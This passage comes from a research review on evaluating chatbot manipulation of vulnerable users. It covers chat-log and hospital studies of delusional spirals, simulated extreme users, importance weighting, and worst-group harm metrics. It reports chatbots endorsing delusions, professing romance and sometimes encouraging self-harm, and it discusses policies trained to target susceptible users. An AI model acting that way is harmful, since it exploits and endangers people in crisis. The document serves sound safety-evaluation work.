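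The grading model was supposed to flag users who submitted to the chatbot, but it sometimes also flagged users who made the chatbot submit to them, for example by having it call them "Master".

All these shares refer to conversations, and converting them to people requires two further numbers. Let r be how many conversations a vulnerable user has for each one that another user has, and let d be the share of a vulnerable user's conversations that reveal the vulnerability. For a small group,

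share of users ≈ share of conversations / (r · d).

If vulnerable users have three times as many conversations as other users and reveal their state in all of them, 0.33% of conversations corresponds to 0.11% of users. If they reveal it in one conversation in ten, the figure is 1.1% of users. Anthropic's privacy rules limited the researchers to single conversations, so they couldn't measure how many conversations vulnerable users have or how often those users reveal their state.

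The risk also varied by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with fewer than 1% of those on software development, which made up roughly 40% of the total. A reference population drawn at random from such logs would consist largely of people in little danger.

### Chat logs from people who reported harm

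Researchers can find more of the extreme responses by asking for chat logs from people who say a chatbot harmed them. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 such users. Some had answered a survey the researchers advertised between September 2025 and January 2026. Others came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people emotionally harmed by AI, and a few had already told their stories to journalists.

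The researchers left out logs that showed no evidence of delusions, weren't in English or were hard to read, so all 19 remaining users showed delusional thinking. Nobody knows how many people these users represent. They or their families had recognised the harm, and they were willing to share very private conversations. Many people who still believe what a chatbot told them would never volunteer.

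Moore and colleagues created 28 labels for user and chatbot behaviour and used a language model to apply them to every message. About 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. All 19 users believed at some point that the chatbot was sentient, and all expressed friendship or romantic interest. One user believed OpenAI was committing genocide against AI, so he wanted revenge on its staff. He died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

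In 9.9% of cases where users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot encouraged or facilitated self-harm. It discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4%. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, so these rates can't be assumed to apply to current chatbots.

The mean conversation length was 82 messages, but the median was 14, so a small number of very long conversations supplied most of the messages. Percentages of messages therefore mainly describe the people who wrote the most.

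This study also shows that automatic detection can be unreliable. Two researchers read every message the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed 69 of 81 for suicidal thoughts but only 82 of 133 for violent ones. One difficulty was telling role play from sincere statements. In ordinary traffic, where sincere cases are much rarer, an equally accurate detector would probably be wrong about a larger share of the messages it flagged.

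*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, used logs from 18 users in the same collection to test other chatbots. The team divided the conversations into overlapping windows of up to 20 messages. Automatic filters picked out promising windows, and eight researchers checked by hand that each showed the behaviour it was meant to test. The team kept up to 50 windows for each of 16 chatbot behaviours, 589 different windows in all. The behaviours include endorsing a delusion, attributing grand significance to the user's ideas, professing romantic feelings, and helping or discouraging someone who wants to cause harm.

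The model under test reads the real conversation up to one of the user's messages and writes the next reply. Another model scores the reply. The test then moves to the user's next message in the original log, regardless of what the tested model wrote. The table gives the share of replies that showed each group of behaviours.

| | Original chatbot's replies | GPT-4o, run again | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
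| **Delusional content** | 86.2% | 50.3% | 15.6% |
| **Sycophancy** | 62.2% | 35.5% | about 21% |
| **Friendship or romance** | 67.0% | 36.0% | 11.1% |
| **Facilitating harm** | 11.7% | 6.7% | below 1% |

The original replies score highest partly because the researchers chose windows in which the chatbot had behaved badly. GPT-4o wrote most of these replies, yet it did much better when it answered the same messages again. Moore and colleagues expected some improvement because of this selection, but they also note that the original chatbot may have had instructions or memories of earlier conversations that the test lacks. If those contributed to its behaviour, the test understates how badly the chatbot behaves with real users.

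Putting 350 earlier messages in front of a window raised the rate of failing to discourage self-harm in users with suicidal thoughts from 30.0% to 41.1%. A testbed with single replies or short conversations may therefore miss behaviour that these users encountered after weeks of chatting.

DelusionEval measures how chatbots respond to people who have already reported harm, so its percentages don't show how common such people are. It also can't show how easily they were influenced, because the user's messages stay the same even when the chatbot writes a sensible reply that might have calmed the person down. The sample is also small and uneven, with one user supplying 99 windows and another only three.

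The logs are still direct evidence of what real people write. One user thanked the chatbot for being "the best mental lab partner a monkey could ask for". A plausibility filter that compares messages with ordinary requests for help might well reject that message as too enthusiastic to be human.

### Hospital records

In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (2026), Bergson, Vassall and colleagues searched the records of 215,712 mental-health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee for AI-related words in notes written between December 2022 and April 2026. They then read the notes of the matching patients who had a diagnosed psychotic disorder. In 28 patients, or 0.013% of the 215,712, they found documented chatbot use that had made the psychosis worse. Another 28 had delusions involving AI but no documented chatbot use, and 17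 had used AI for unrelated purposes such as finding recipes.

The true number is probably higher. A case could appear only if the patient mentioned the chatbot, the doctor wrote it down and the search caught the wording. But the count could also include patients whose psychosis would have worsened without the chatbot.

Bergson and colleagues write that their 0.013% converges with OpenAI's estimates of 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages. The agreement is close to meaningless because the figures measure different things. Bergson's figure is the share of psychiatric patients, over more than three years, whose psychosis a chatbot appears to have made worse. OpenAI's figures are the shares of all users in a week, and of all messages, that show possible signs of psychosis or mania, whether or not the chatbot contributed.

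The comparison between patients is more informative. Of the 28 whose psychosis worsened with chatbot use, 17 were having their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 with unrelated AI use and 8 of the 28 with delusions about AI. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be particularly vulnerable early in the illness. Doctors may also ask more about a patient's recent life during a first episode, which would produce the same pattern.

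In 18 of the 28 patients, the chatbot seemed to make existing symptoms worse. The researchers classified only 3 as previously healthy people with new symptoms. Almost all of the 28 had taken psychiatric medication before. This makes it harder to blame the chatbot for their illness, but they are just as relevant to a manipulation testbed, because chatbots have users who are already ill.

In a similar review of psychiatrists' notes, cited in Moore and colleagues' study of the 19 logs, Olsen and colleagues found 38 patients whose mental health a chatbot may have harmed. Like the 28 at Vanderbilt, these are patients whose doctors noticed possible harm, so 38 is better treated as a minimum than as an estimate.

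### What a single case can prove

If a reviewer wants to discard an exploit because no human would respond that way, one verified example of a person who did is enough to refute the claim, although individual cases can't show how common the response is.

*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) reports a case from a London hospital in which the parents of a 13-year-old girl found thousands of messages to a chatbot on her phone. The chatbot had falsely told her that a boy returned her feelings, and its answers about past lives suggested that she had supernatural powers. She arrived at hospital with delusions of grandeur, a slight fever and episodes of confusion, so doctors investigated physical causes too. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose chatbot seemed to confirm his delusions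 and contradicted medical advice. The doctors attributed his illness to drugs.

*The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 review of how patients use chatbots, concludes that reports of this kind can suggest how a chatbot might feed delusions but cannot establish that it causes or worsens psychosis. This seriously limits their use for measuring how much harm chatbots do, but it matters less for a plausibility filter. To show that a response isn't a simulator artifact, researchers need to know that a real person gave it in a similar situation, even if drugs or an earlier illness help explain why.

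The situation has to be similar, though. A log of a man believing a chatbot's confirmation of his delusions doesn't prove that Martin, after eight months without a bet, would thank a chatbot for suggesting a stake. The log also has to be genuine. For some of the 19 users Moore and colleagues studied, journalists had independently investigated the events in the conversations.

Lawsuits can reveal more cases, but a complaint presents the claimant's side, and lawyers select the passages that support it. Digital Trends, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that people had filed at least 13 lawsuits against OpenAI over alleged harm from GPT-4o. The Journal also linked long ChatGPT conversations in 2025 to at least seven suicides, one murder-suicide and one mass shooting, though some cases also involved other AI models. These links don't prove that the chatbot caused the deaths.

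Dividing 13 lawsuits by 900 million users gives one lawsuit per 69 million users or so, but this can't be used as a rate of harm, because most people who are harmed don't sue and a lawsuit doesn't show that the allegation is true. Lawsuits and press reports also overrepresent dramatic outcomes. A chatbot that persuades thousands of people to waste small sums would probably produce no headlines and very few lawsuits.

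### Experiments and the spread between people

A controlled experiment can come closer to measuring susceptibility, because the researchers decide who faces the manipulation. But the results are usually averages. For example, Sabour and colleagues found a five- to eightfold rise in the odds of an inferior choice, which could mean that most people gave in somewhat more often or that some gave in almost every time.

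If one group faces the manipulation and another doesn't, the averages only limit how many people it swayed. Let p₁ be the share who choose the inferior option with manipulation and p₀ the share who choose it without. Then the share of people whose choice the manipulation changed for the worse is

at least p₁ − p₀, and at most the smaller of p₁ and 1 − p₀.

If 20% of people would choose the inferior option without manipulation, a sixfold rise in the odds brings the share to 60%. The manipulation then swayed at least 40% of people towards that option, and as many as 60% if it also deterred everyone who would otherwise have chosen the inferior option.

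Even an exact average success rate for a manipulation wouldn't show how many people are highly susceptible to it. A 10% rate could mean that the manipulation has a 10% chance of working on anyone, or that it always works on a tenth of people and never on the rest. Trying it once on each person would give the same result in both cases. After five independent attempts per person, only one person in 100,000 would have given way every time in the first case, compared with one in ten in the second.

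Researchers would therefore have to try similar manipulations on the same people several times. If each person i gives way with a fixed probability sᵢ, the average of these probabilities is m, and each person faces k independent attempts, the number of times people give way has a variance of

k · m · (1 − m) + k · (k − 1) · Var(s).

Some of the variance in how many manipulation attempts succeed on each person comes from chance, and the rest comes from differences in susceptibility. With five attempts and an average success rate of 10%, the variance is 0.45 if everyone is equally susceptible and 2.25 if a tenth of people fall for every attempt and the rest fall for none. An experiment to measure this would need attempts that look unrelated, because people who notice one manipulation may become more careful. It would also need harmless stakes and an explanation to participants afterwards.

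According to the title of a 2026 study by Carrillo and colleagues, which Moore and colleagues cite, language models can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues. If that is right, average effects on political opinion don't show the sharp division between people who can be persuaded and people who can't. Even then, the people who can be persuaded on these issues may not be the same people who are susceptible to encouragement to gamble or to stop taking medication.

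Sample size is another obstacle. If 0.07% of the 10,101 participants in the research by Akbulut and colleagues had shown signs of psychosis or mania in the week they took part, that would have been only seven people across nine studies. The real number was probably smaller, since people in crisis are less likely to sign up for research and ethics committees often require researchers to exclude them. A study would need about 143,000 people from the general population to expect even 100 such participants. Recruiting through clinics or support groups would be much easier, but the researchers would need another source for how common these people are among a chatbot's users.

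## Building simulated populations that include extreme users

A manipulation testbed can reveal harm to highly susceptible people only if some of its simulated users resemble them. Language models seldom produce such users unless asked to, and a random sample would contain very few. Researchers therefore have to build extreme users on purpose, decide how many to include, and check that they are realistic rather than exaggerated.

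### Why ordinary simulators lack extremes

Most simulated users are assistant models playing the role of a user. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh et al., 2026) points out that developers train assistants to be helpful and explicit, while real users may be ambiguous, impatient or uncooperative.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared simulated users with real ones. They gave 451 people and 31 simulators the same 165 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight or returning an order, with the same AI agent, GPT-5.2. The people then rated the agent, and language models rated the same conversations.

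| Share of the user's turns | People | GPT-4o as the user |
|---|---|---|
| **Short** | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| **Polite** | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| **Expressing uncertainty** | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| **Switching to another approach** | 8.4% | 19.1% |

When something went wrong, real customers sometimes complained that the agent was being ridiculous, while simulated customers tended to politely suggest trying something else. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people but did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the easiest one. The simulated ratings were also too generous. GPT-5.1 overrated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale, although it was slightly harsher than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

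In a manipulation testbed, this evenly spread cooperation can cause both false alarms and missed vulnerabilities. Simulated users who go along with everything make a manipulation look more effective than it is. But a population of moderately agreeable users lacks the few who would risk their wages on what a chatbot tells them, so the test can miss vulnerabilities that affect those people.

The behaviour scores in the study can't show whether a simulator includes such people, because they compare averages. For each feature, the score is

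100 · 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H),

where M is the simulator's average and H is the human average. For politeness, GPT-4o's figures give about 48 out of 100. A simulator whose users were all polite in exactly 15.3% of their turns would score 100, even if some real customers are polite throughout and others never are.

Describing the problem to the simulator didn't solve it. In a small trial on 50 tasks, Zhou, Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a persona prompt based on their findings. Some features moved closer to the human figures, but the overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The researchers don't take this as proof that prompting can't work. Their human participants were paid to play customers, so people with their own money at stake may behave more extremely than anyone in the study did.

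### How many random draws it takes

Suppose a type of user makes up a share p of the population. The probability that n random draws include at least one such user is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For this to reach 95%, researchers need

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p.

A simulated population drawn at random needs 149 users to have a 95% chance of including at least one of a type that makes up 2% of users, the share who were gameable in the experiment by Williams and colleagues. It needs about 4,300 if the type makes up only 0.07%, the share of ChatGPT users who show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week.

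Researchers can learn little from one such user about how often a manipulation works. To get 50 on average, they would need 2,500 draws for a type that makes up 2% of people, and about 71,000 for one that makes up 0.07%. These numbers assume that the simulator produces each type as often as it occurs among real people. A simulator that makes every user a pleasant customer will produce extreme users less often, or never.

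### Oversampling with importance weights

Researchers can avoid most of these draws by including more extreme users than the real population has and correcting for it afterwards. Let p(u) be the share of real users who are of type u, and q(u) the share of test runs that use this type. Each run gets an importance weight

w(u) = p(u) / q(u),

and the estimated rate of harm in the real population is

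(1/n) · Σ w(uᵢ) · hᵢ,

where hᵢ is 1 if the manipulation harmed the user in run i and 0 if it didn't.

Suppose susceptible users make up 1% of the population and researchers give them half of 1,000 runs. Each of those runs has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each run with another user has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. If the manipulation harms 450 of the 500 susceptible users and one of the 500 others, the unweighted rate of harm is 45.1%. The weighted estimate is

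(450 × 0.02 + 1 × 1.98) / 1,000 ≈ 1.1%.

The real share of susceptible users is very uncertain, but researchers can replace the assumed 1% by changing the weights, without repeating the test. The same results give a harm rate of about 0.3% if susceptible users make up 0.1% of the population, and 4.7% if they make up 5%.

How many runs a group should get depends on the purpose of the test. Giving susceptible users half the runs works well for studying them. With 500 runs, the standard error of their 90% harm rate is about 1.3 percentage points, compared with 9.5 for the ten runs they would get on average in a random sample. But half is too many for estimating total harm, because each ordinary user then counts almost twice as much as in a random sample. One more harmed ordinary user would raise the estimate by about 0.2 percentage points, nearly a fifth of the total.

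For the most precise total, each group's number of runs should be proportional to

π · √(h · (1 − h)),

where π is its share of the population and h its rate of harm. In the example, susceptible users would get about 6% of the runs. Researchers don't know the rates of harm in advance, but they can estimate them in a small pilot.

Weights work badly for types of user that the simulator rarely produces. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage and warns that it can make weights extremely large. Suppose gamblers who hide their debts make up 1% of real users but only 0.01% of simulated ones. A sample of 1,000 runs will probably contain none. If one appears, it gets a weight of 100, and harm to that one user adds ten percentage points to the estimated rate of harm.

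Importance weights also can't correct for the effect of oversampling on training. A policy trained on a population in which half the users are susceptible may learn to manipulate everyone, while one trained on a population in which 2% are susceptible may learn to target those users. Reweighting the first policy's results shows how it would affect real users, but not what a policy would have learned from them. Researchers studying targeting can train with a realistic share of susceptible users and oversample only when they test the finished policy. Importance weights restore each group's real share, and giving harm to a vulnerable group more weight than that is a separate choice about values.

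### Rare users and rare replies

The chatbot's harmful reply may be rare too. If 1% of users are susceptible and the chatbot gives the harmful reply in one of every 10,000 conversations, a susceptible user will receive it in one conversation in a million. Researchers would need about three million random conversations for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman and Gillman, 2026) makes the general point that events nobody observed during development can become prominent once enough people use a model.

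Several recent methods find rare replies with fewer samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that, for some queries, harmful outputs appear only after 10,000 or more samples. Its method draws replies from a second, deliberately unsafe model and weights each one by its probability under the tested model divided by its probability under the unsafe model. A reply with a probability of 0.1 under the unsafe model and 0.0001 under the tested model gets a weight of 0.001.

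The method in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) needs no second model. It starts many replies and periodically moves the sampling budget to those whose openings look more likely to lead to the rare event, based on signals inside the model. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes another approach, which uses extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, to forecast from a small test how risks grow with the number of users.

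The weights in these methods are exact because researchers can calculate how probable a reply is under a language model whose probabilities they can access, but they have no such way to calculate what share of real people resemble Martin. The methods are therefore most useful once somebody has built the extreme user, for finding out how often an untrained policy would give that user a harmful reply. After training has made the exploit common, ordinary sampling will find it.

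### Users built from clinical descriptions

One way to build extreme users is to start from what clinicians know about mental illness. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) does this with a system called SIM-VAIL. The system combines five psychiatric vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want from a chatbot, including confirmation of a belief, permission for something risky, reassurance, and closeness to the chatbot.

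Each of the 30 resulting profiles had three conversations of up to ten turns with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810. Of these, 324 involved psychosis or mania. A random draw of 810 users from a population in which 0.07% show signs of either would have had only a 43% chance of including even one such user.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually played the user, and a model from the same family rated how concerning each chatbot's behaviour was on a scale from 1 to 10. Behaviour was rated most concerning with simulated users who had psychosis or mania, and least concerning with those who had obsessive-compulsive disorder. Even users with obsessive-compulsive disorder received concerning replies when they sought dependence on the chatbot or help with risky plans. Mentally healthy simulated users with the same six aims received significantly less concerning replies. Newer chatbots generally did better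 than older ones, except for Grok.

These results suggest that a testbed needs combinations of traits and aims, since neither determines the risk alone. The scores also depend on which models play the user and the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best score of the chatbots tested, at 1.02. When GPT-5 replaced Claude in both roles, that score rose to 1.9, still well below the next best chatbot's 3.02 in the original test.

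Twenty-seven clinicians rated 488 exchanges and found most of the simulated users believable. They judged 44% of the exchanges genuine, 36% broadly plausible and 1% clearly artificial. But Weilnhammer and colleagues stress that the profiles are approximations that nobody has calibrated against real patients and that don't capture the full variety of psychiatric illness. They call the result a "risk floor".

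That description fits the range of problems better than their frequency. The model playing the user had instructions to stay true to its profile and also to choose messages likely to make the chatbot fail. Real patients rarely try to make a chatbot fail, so it may fail less often with them than it did in the test. This doesn't matter much for finding exploits, but it means the test's failure rate can't be used as hᵢ in an estimate of real-world harm.

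### Users built from reported cases

*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) started from 40 public reports of chatbots reinforcing delusions, taken from news stories, court documents and people's own accounts. A language model recombined details from these cases into 30 personas, none of which matches a real individual. The personas believe that an AI is sentient or godlike, depend on one emotionally, or think they have received a spiritual revelation.

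Each conversation had 16 turns and moved from casual chat to mild distress, moderate distress and finally thoughts of self-harm or of harming others. Every persona also had a matched version with the same distress but no delusion. There were 4,200 conversations in total across six chatbots.

With deluded users, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed the delusion to some degree in fewer than 5% of their replies. Llama-3.3-70B did so in 41%, and three smaller open models did so in 53% to 61%. In the conversations without delusions, all six models stayed below 6%. Including one kind of extreme user therefore doesn't make up for leaving out another, since a testbed with many distressed users but no deluded ones would have missed the main difference between the chatbots.

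When prompted to assess distress first, the models detected at least moderate distress in 88% or more of the deluded users' final turns, nearly as often as in the matched conversations, so the failure wasn't due to missed distress. But OLMo-3-7B directed deluded users to help in only 8.3% of replies during the harm phase, compared with 37.2% for users with the same distress and no delusion. How quickly distress grew made no detectable difference to the average results.

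Two raters with clinical training checked a sample of the simulated users' messages. Their ratings agreed well with the intended level of distress (a weighted kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) and moderately well on whether a delusion was present (0.57). Aquilina and colleagues still describe the messages as stylised compared with real chat logs. The simulated conversations covered only three delusional themes and were much shorter than many in the published cases.

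Both this study and SIM-VAIL measure how the chatbot treats the user, not whether the simulated user gives in as a real person would. They can supply believable extreme users for a manipulation testbed, but they don't validate how those users react to manipulation.

### The most varied simulator was the least consistent

*SimAI* (Li, Narang and colleagues, 2026) tries to model why a user reacts in a certain way. It represents each of 516 psychotherapy cases from a medical journal as a network of triggers, thoughts, emotions, behaviours and physical sensations. An arrow from one to another means the first causes, triggers or reinforces the second. For Martin, a text about football might trigger an urge to bet, the urge might cause shame, and the shame might lead him to hide the bet from his family.

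One model, the Observer, builds the network from a patient's profile. A second, the Actor, uses it to play the patient. Some connections are hidden at first, but the conversation can reveal them. The Observer then reconstructs the network from the simulated patient's messages, and training steers the Actor toward conversations whose reconstructed network is close to the original. This rewards the Actor for expressing the underlying psychology without requiring specific wording.

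Li and colleagues ran each of 45 short profiles four times and compared the details that emerged. For the sets of details V₁ and V₂ from two runs, they measured

1 − |V₁ ∩ V₂| / |V₁ ∪ V₂|.

If a simulated patient named Martin blames his gambling on debt and loneliness in one run, and on debt and boredom in another, the runs share one of three details and so differ by 0.67. SimAI averaged 0.973 on this measure of variation, higher than three earlier patient simulators. It followed the written profile slightly less closely than two of them, scoring 0.941 compared with 0.994 and 0.972. Li and colleagues validated the measure on simulated patients, so it doesn't show how much variation would be realistic.

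Li and colleagues also asked 30 mental-health professionals and trainees to interview all four simulators. SimAI received the highest average rating for authenticity, 4.60 out of 5. Its average rating for consistency with its role was only 3.87, compared with 4.47 for the best of the other simulators. They suggest that the raters may have seen psychologically plausible variation as inconsistency.

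Consistency may therefore be a poor measure of plausibility. A filter that required an average consistency of 4 would discard SimAI and keep its most consistent rival, even though the raters found SimAI the most authentic. Tennenholtz and colleagues' results also suggest that a strict consistency threshold may remove the surprising reactions that researchers built a more varied population to produce.

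The evidence is limited because the ratings are averages for whole simulators, which don't show whether the conversations that seemed inconsistent also seemed authentic. A simulated patient who forgets his own history, for example, would be inconsistent without being realistic. Researchers could settle this by comparing the two ratings for each conversation and asking raters which moments seemed out of character.

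Li and colleagues also used 42 simulated users to test three chatbots in long conversations about delusions and similar problems. GPT-4o had the highest risk score and Claude Opus 4.5 the lowest, with Gemini 3 Pro in between. Li and colleagues caution that such results are only as valid as the simulated users, and that the clinicians' approval doesn't show that the networks match what drives real patients. They also warn that developers who train chatbots against simulated users could end up optimising for simulator artifacts.

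### Does matching average outcomes help?

Researchers can also judge a simulator by its effect on the system it talks to. *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) calls a simulator outcome-calibrated if agents succeed and fail with it as they do with people. The paper's method, CUE, converts a recorded conversation into a list of numbers that represents the user's behaviour and style, then turns the list into instructions for a simulator. It can also generate new lists to create users who were not in the recordings.

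They tested CUE on 483 of the human conversations from the customer-service study, in which the agent had succeeded 61% of the time. The table shows results with Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite as the simulator. RealUserSim takes its profiles from real conversations, and PPol, from *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026), searches for instructions that make users more humanlike.

| | Naturalness of the user, from 0 to 1 | Error in the agent's success rate |
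|---|---|---|
| **No persona** | not measured | 21 points |
| **RealUserSim** | 0.28 | 32 points |
| **PPol** | 0.89 | 34 points |
| **CUE** | 0.57 | 12 points |

The users who seemed most natural gave the least accurate success rate. PPol has an advantage on this measure of naturalness because its developers optimised it for the same list of features. Still, making a user sound more human doesn't guarantee realistic outcomes. CUE isn't always best, since with Llama 3.1 8B as the simulator it was off by 35 points, compared with 21 for the same model without a persona.

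Phan and colleagues trained their simulator, MIMESIS, to show 13 difficult behaviours found in real conversations, such as keeping some requirements secret, gradually demanding more, and refusing to clarify a request. They report that an agent based on GPT-5.5 succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with human users and in 82.4% to 84.4% when three leading models played the user. With simulators trained to simulate users, including MIMESIS, its success rate was within 10.3 percentage points of its rate with people.

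Zhou, Sun and colleagues measured the same human figure with GPT-5.2, so Phan and colleagues may have taken it from that earlier study. If they did, some of the gap comes from a better agent rather than easier users, and a simulator that matched 63.6% exactly would be harder to deal with than real people.

Even a sound match on average would be almost no evidence that a simulator is right about extreme users, since small groups barely affect an average. A simulator that comes within 10 percentage points of the human rate could be completely wrong about a tenth of all users. The average is also too imprecise to show whether the simulator is right about 2% of users, because with 483 conversations, the margin of error for a 61% success rate is about four points either way.

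Kantharuban and Mueller also checked whether the simulator reproduced individual people's outcomes. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing at the human success rate gives about 0.5, CUE's best score was 0.62. This test is more informative than comparing averages, but the score suggests that the simulators are still poor at predicting who will succeed.

Another comparison, of the writing style of real and simulated users in a collection of casual conversations, is more relevant to extremes. Of CUE's conversations, 81% were within a small distance of a human one, compared with 67% for the next-best simulator. But only 69% of the human conversations were that close to one of CUE's, while two other simulators covered 78% and 80%. CUE's users were more likely to resemble some real person, but they left out more of the real people than those two simulators did. A strict plausibility filter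 would favour CUE, although people with unusual styles may well be among those CUE leaves out.

A population of simulated users needs tail calibration, which means matching real people in the rare, extreme range as well as on average. If s is the probability that a person gives way to a certain manipulation, the simulated and real shares of people with s above t should agree even when t is high:

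P_sim(s > t) ≈ P_real(s > t).

Customer-service results can't establish this, because someone who argues fiercely over a refund may still be easy to flatter. Establishing it would require repeated manipulation attempts on the same real people.

### When an extreme user becomes a caricature

If a researcher tells a language model to play a gullible gambler, it may produce a simulated user who announces in his first message that he always obeys his chatbot. Phan and colleagues cite work on RealUserSim that documented this problem and called it "directive amplification". Hand-written instructions led to exaggerated behaviour, and how exaggerated it was depended on the underlying model. The same profile can therefore produce a believable user with one model and an absurd one with another, so a plausibility threshold chosen for the first model may not suit the second.

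Simulated patients have similar faults. *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (2026) names oversharing and too little variety as the most common. *PatientAct* (2026) attributes the oversharing to profiles that list facts about a person without connecting them. Every fact then has the same importance, and the simulator has no basis for deciding what the person would rather keep private.

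Simulated users who overshare can distort a test of whether a policy targets susceptible people. A real gambler might mention his debts only after several conversations, if at all. A simulated gambler who lists them at once gives the policy every cue it needs to identify him as susceptible. The test then overstates how easily the policy could single out such people, even if each of his statements is plausible.

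The opposite can happen in a long conversation, as the simulated user drifts away from the assigned character. *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) cites earlier research in which the persona as a whole became less faithful even though each line still fitted the one before. Mental-health personas were the hardest to keep stable. If a dependent Martin gradually becomes sensible, a filter that checks only neighbouring messages won't detect that the test has lost its extreme user.

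Expert ratings may not be enough to detect caricature. A clinician may find a simulated patient convincing because it resembles a textbook case. *The Average Patient* (2026) points out that benchmarks of simulated patients generally measure whether a transcript looks plausible to a rater, without comparing the answers with detailed data from real respondents. The clinicians' ratings of SIM-VAIL and SimAI have this limitation too.

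According to the same study, clinical psychologists detect people who feign illness by looking for rare symptoms, improbable combinations of symptoms, and implausible severity. Researchers could apply these checks to a simulated population. Suppose each of five symptoms occurs in 20% of patients with a certain diagnosis. If the symptoms were independent, only about one patient in 3,000 would have all five. Real symptoms tend to occur together, so the true share would be higher, and researchers would have to take it from patient data. But if half of the simulated patients had all five, the population would almost certainly be a caricature.

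Any one of those simulated patients could still resemble a real person, so a filter that evaluates users one at a time has to keep them all or risk discarding a real type. Importance weights can instead reduce the whole group to its proper share. Weighting helps only when the simulator produces a combination too often, and it can't fix a reaction that no real person would have.

Better instructions can prevent some caricatures. The prompts in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* require difficult traits to fit the person's life, so a distracted user needs a reason to be distracted. *Beyond Prompt* (2026) describes a more precise method for simulating patients with cognitive impairment. It adds an adjustable signal to the model's internal states, so researchers can vary the severity of the impairment instead of relying on a general description.

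A testbed could vary susceptibility in the same way. Researchers might create ten versions of Martin, from sceptical to wholly dependent, and record at which version an exploit starts to work and at which clinicians stop finding him believable. If the exploit works on the fourth version and clinicians accept the first seven, it doesn't matter that the tenth is a caricature. If the exploit works only from the eighth version on, the researchers need evidence from real people before dismissing it, because the clinicians may never have met anyone so dependent on a chatbot.

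## Giving vulnerable groups more weight in the result

Testing extreme users separately gives researchers a rate of harm for each group. To compare two models, they usually combine these rates into one score, so someone has to decide how heavily to weight harm to susceptible users. Importance weights only restore each group's real share of the population, so they don't settle this.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of ways to align models with people who disagree with one another, points out that a model can match the overall distribution of answers and still misrepresent particular groups. Researchers therefore have to state whose preferences define success or, in a manipulation testbed, whose harm determines the result.

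### Two models and four scores

Suppose 2% of users are susceptible. Model A harms 1% of ordinary users and 10% of susceptible ones, while model B harms 0.5% and 30%. Let π_g be the share of users in group g and h_g the group's rate of harm. The population mean is

Σ π_g · h_g.

This gives 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 10% = 1.18% for model A and 0.98 × 0.5% + 0.02 × 30% = 1.09% for model B. B scores better because it harms 109 people in 10,000, while A harms 118.

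A weighted mean lets harm to some groups count for more. If group g has weight v_g, the score is

Σ v_g · π_g · h_g / Σ v_g · π_g.

If ordinary users have a weight of 1, A becomes the better model once the weight for susceptible users exceeds about 1.23. In a population of 10,000, choosing A spares 40 susceptible users (20 victims instead of 60) but harms 49 more ordinary users (98 instead of 49), so the break-even weight is 49/40, or 1.225. Anyone who thinks harm to a susceptible person matters a quarter more than the same harm to somebody else should prefer A.

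The worst-group score ignores every group except the one with the highest rate of harm:

max over g of h_g.

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained image and text classifiers to minimise the loss on the worst group, because good average results had hidden failures on rare groups. A bird classifier trained in the usual way classified 97.3% of photographs correctly overall but only 60.0% of those in its worst group. In the two-model example, the worst-group harm rate is 10% for A and 30% for B. But a third model that harmed 9.9% of users in every group would do better than both on this measure, even though it would harm 990 people in 10,000.

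Conditional value at risk lies between these extremes. It is the average risk among a chosen share of users, those who are worst off.

| | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Population mean** | 1.18% | 1.09% | B |
| **Weighted mean, susceptible users count double** | 1.35% | 1.66% | A |
| **Average over the worst-off 5% of users** | 4.6% | 12.3% | A |
| **Worst-group score** | 10% | 30% | A |

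Giving vulnerable groups extra weight needs a justification, because the population mean already counts everyone equally and the 49 additional ordinary victims are harmed too. One argument is that each susceptible user bears a far higher risk. Another is that susceptible users may suffer more from the same exploit, for example by losing a month's wages where someone else loses a small sum. If researchers already count the bigger loss as a greater harm, adding a weight for the same reason would count it twice.

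The ranking also depends on the share of susceptible users, which nobody has measured. If that share were 2.5% instead of 2%, A would rank ahead on the population mean without any extra weight. If it were 0.1%, A would rank ahead only with a weight of about 25.

### Averaging over the worst-off users

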